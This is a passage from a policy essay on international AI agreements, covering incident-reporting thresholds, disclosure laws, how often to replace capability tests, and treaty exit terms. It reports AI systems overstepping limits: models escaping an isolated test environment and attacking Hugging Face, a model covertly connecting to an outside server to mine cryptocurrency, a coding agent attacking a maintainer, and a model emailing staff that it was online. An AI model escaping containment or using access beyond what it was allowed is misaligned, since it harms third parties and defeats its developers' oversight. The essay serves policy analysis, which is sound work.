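The verdict is to escalate because of the third row. Without it, the limited damage would have led only to an alert, so "loss of developer control" needs a careful definition. Gomez and colleagues gave only an alert to the coding agent that attacked a maintainer, although they classified the case as loss of control. The agent's operator was never identified, so it was hard to say whose control it had escaped. OpenAI's case is clearer because the models got out of an isolated environment the company had built.

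An example from China shows that the interest is shared. According to *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), developers affiliated with Alibaba found in March that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In April, an Anthropic model under test emailed a staff member to say it was on the internet. If governments had been sharing such reports, they might have seen a pattern before July.

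Timing would have been a problem even with good criteria. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026, Time magazine) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and went to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have spent those days watching a highly capable automated attack with an American origin. A channel should therefore accept an early message such as "this may be ours, and we are checking", and a fuller report later.

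The law also didn't clearly require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth explains that the Californian and New York laws require disclosure only when an incident risks catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues point to a Californian clause that applies, even without confirmed harm, when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but breaking out of a test isn't obviously deception. States whose agreement relied on these laws for information would not have learned of the incident.

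The attack also bears on who should run shared tests, because a test caused it. An inspector who removes a model's safeguards to measure its full ability recreates the conditions of the July attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems in nuclear plants, told Time that a test environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. A joint test site should have no outside connection, and any candidate that can't provide such a site should be ruled out. The attack involved an internal prototype, which a limit that applied only at release would not have covered, so at least the warning line should apply during development.

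### Keeping the limit current

States will have to replace tests much more often than they renegotiate treaties. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have states meet at least once a year to revise a compute threshold, and another paper they cite suggests a review every couple of months. For cyber tests, a review every three months seems about right, with an extra one whenever a new model shows an unusual jump in capability.

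Reviews help only if there are new tests to adopt. Suppose the best models beat a cyber range after six months, and a new one takes nine months to build. The technical group then needs at least two new ranges under construction at all times, plus a finished one in reserve. It should test several models on the reserve range while they still score differently on the old one. If it waits until the best models have solved the old range, it won't know which score on the new range corresponds to the old limit.

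Replacing outdated tests should also be automatic. If both governments had to approve each new test, the one that benefited more from keeping the old test could delay. They could agree in advance that once any model solves 80% of a benchmark, a reserve test replaces it within 30 days unless both governments object. The technical group could change the tasks, but only the governments could change the level of ability that counts as dangerous, so that a policy dispute couldn't be hidden in a technical update.

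The rule needs a default for when no reserve test is ready. It would be safer to treat new models that reach the old test's ceiling as "undetermined", with extra safeguards until a new test exists, than to keep the old test in force or let the limit lapse. The old test would give every strong model the same score, and letting the limit lapse would reward whoever had blocked the replacement. The "undetermined" status would also give both governments a reason to pay for a new test.

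### A way out

An agreement should also specify how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that none of the arms and environmental treaties it reviewed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their terms on ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

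Finke recommends that a limit on AI development last for a fixed period. A new organisation set up at the start would use that time to work out what would make further development safe, and states would then relax the limit step by step. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race ahead, much as the United States rushed through its large nuclear tests before 1976. Relaxing the limit only when conditions based on safety research are met would match the danger better, though companies would have a strong motive to satisfy the wording of those conditions without serving their purpose.

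States could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest recorded construction of a leading data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would be free to respond by the time it was finished. The notice is short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

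For a limit on releasing models, the same four months may be too short. The remaining state would need that time to prepare its defences, and the departing state could publish an open-weight model it had held back on the day its notice ran out. A better rule would require the departing state, when it gives notice, to disclose the test results of every model it has held back, so that the other side knows which capabilities to prepare for. The duty to protect the other side's secret test questions should continue after withdrawal, or neither government would dare to share them.
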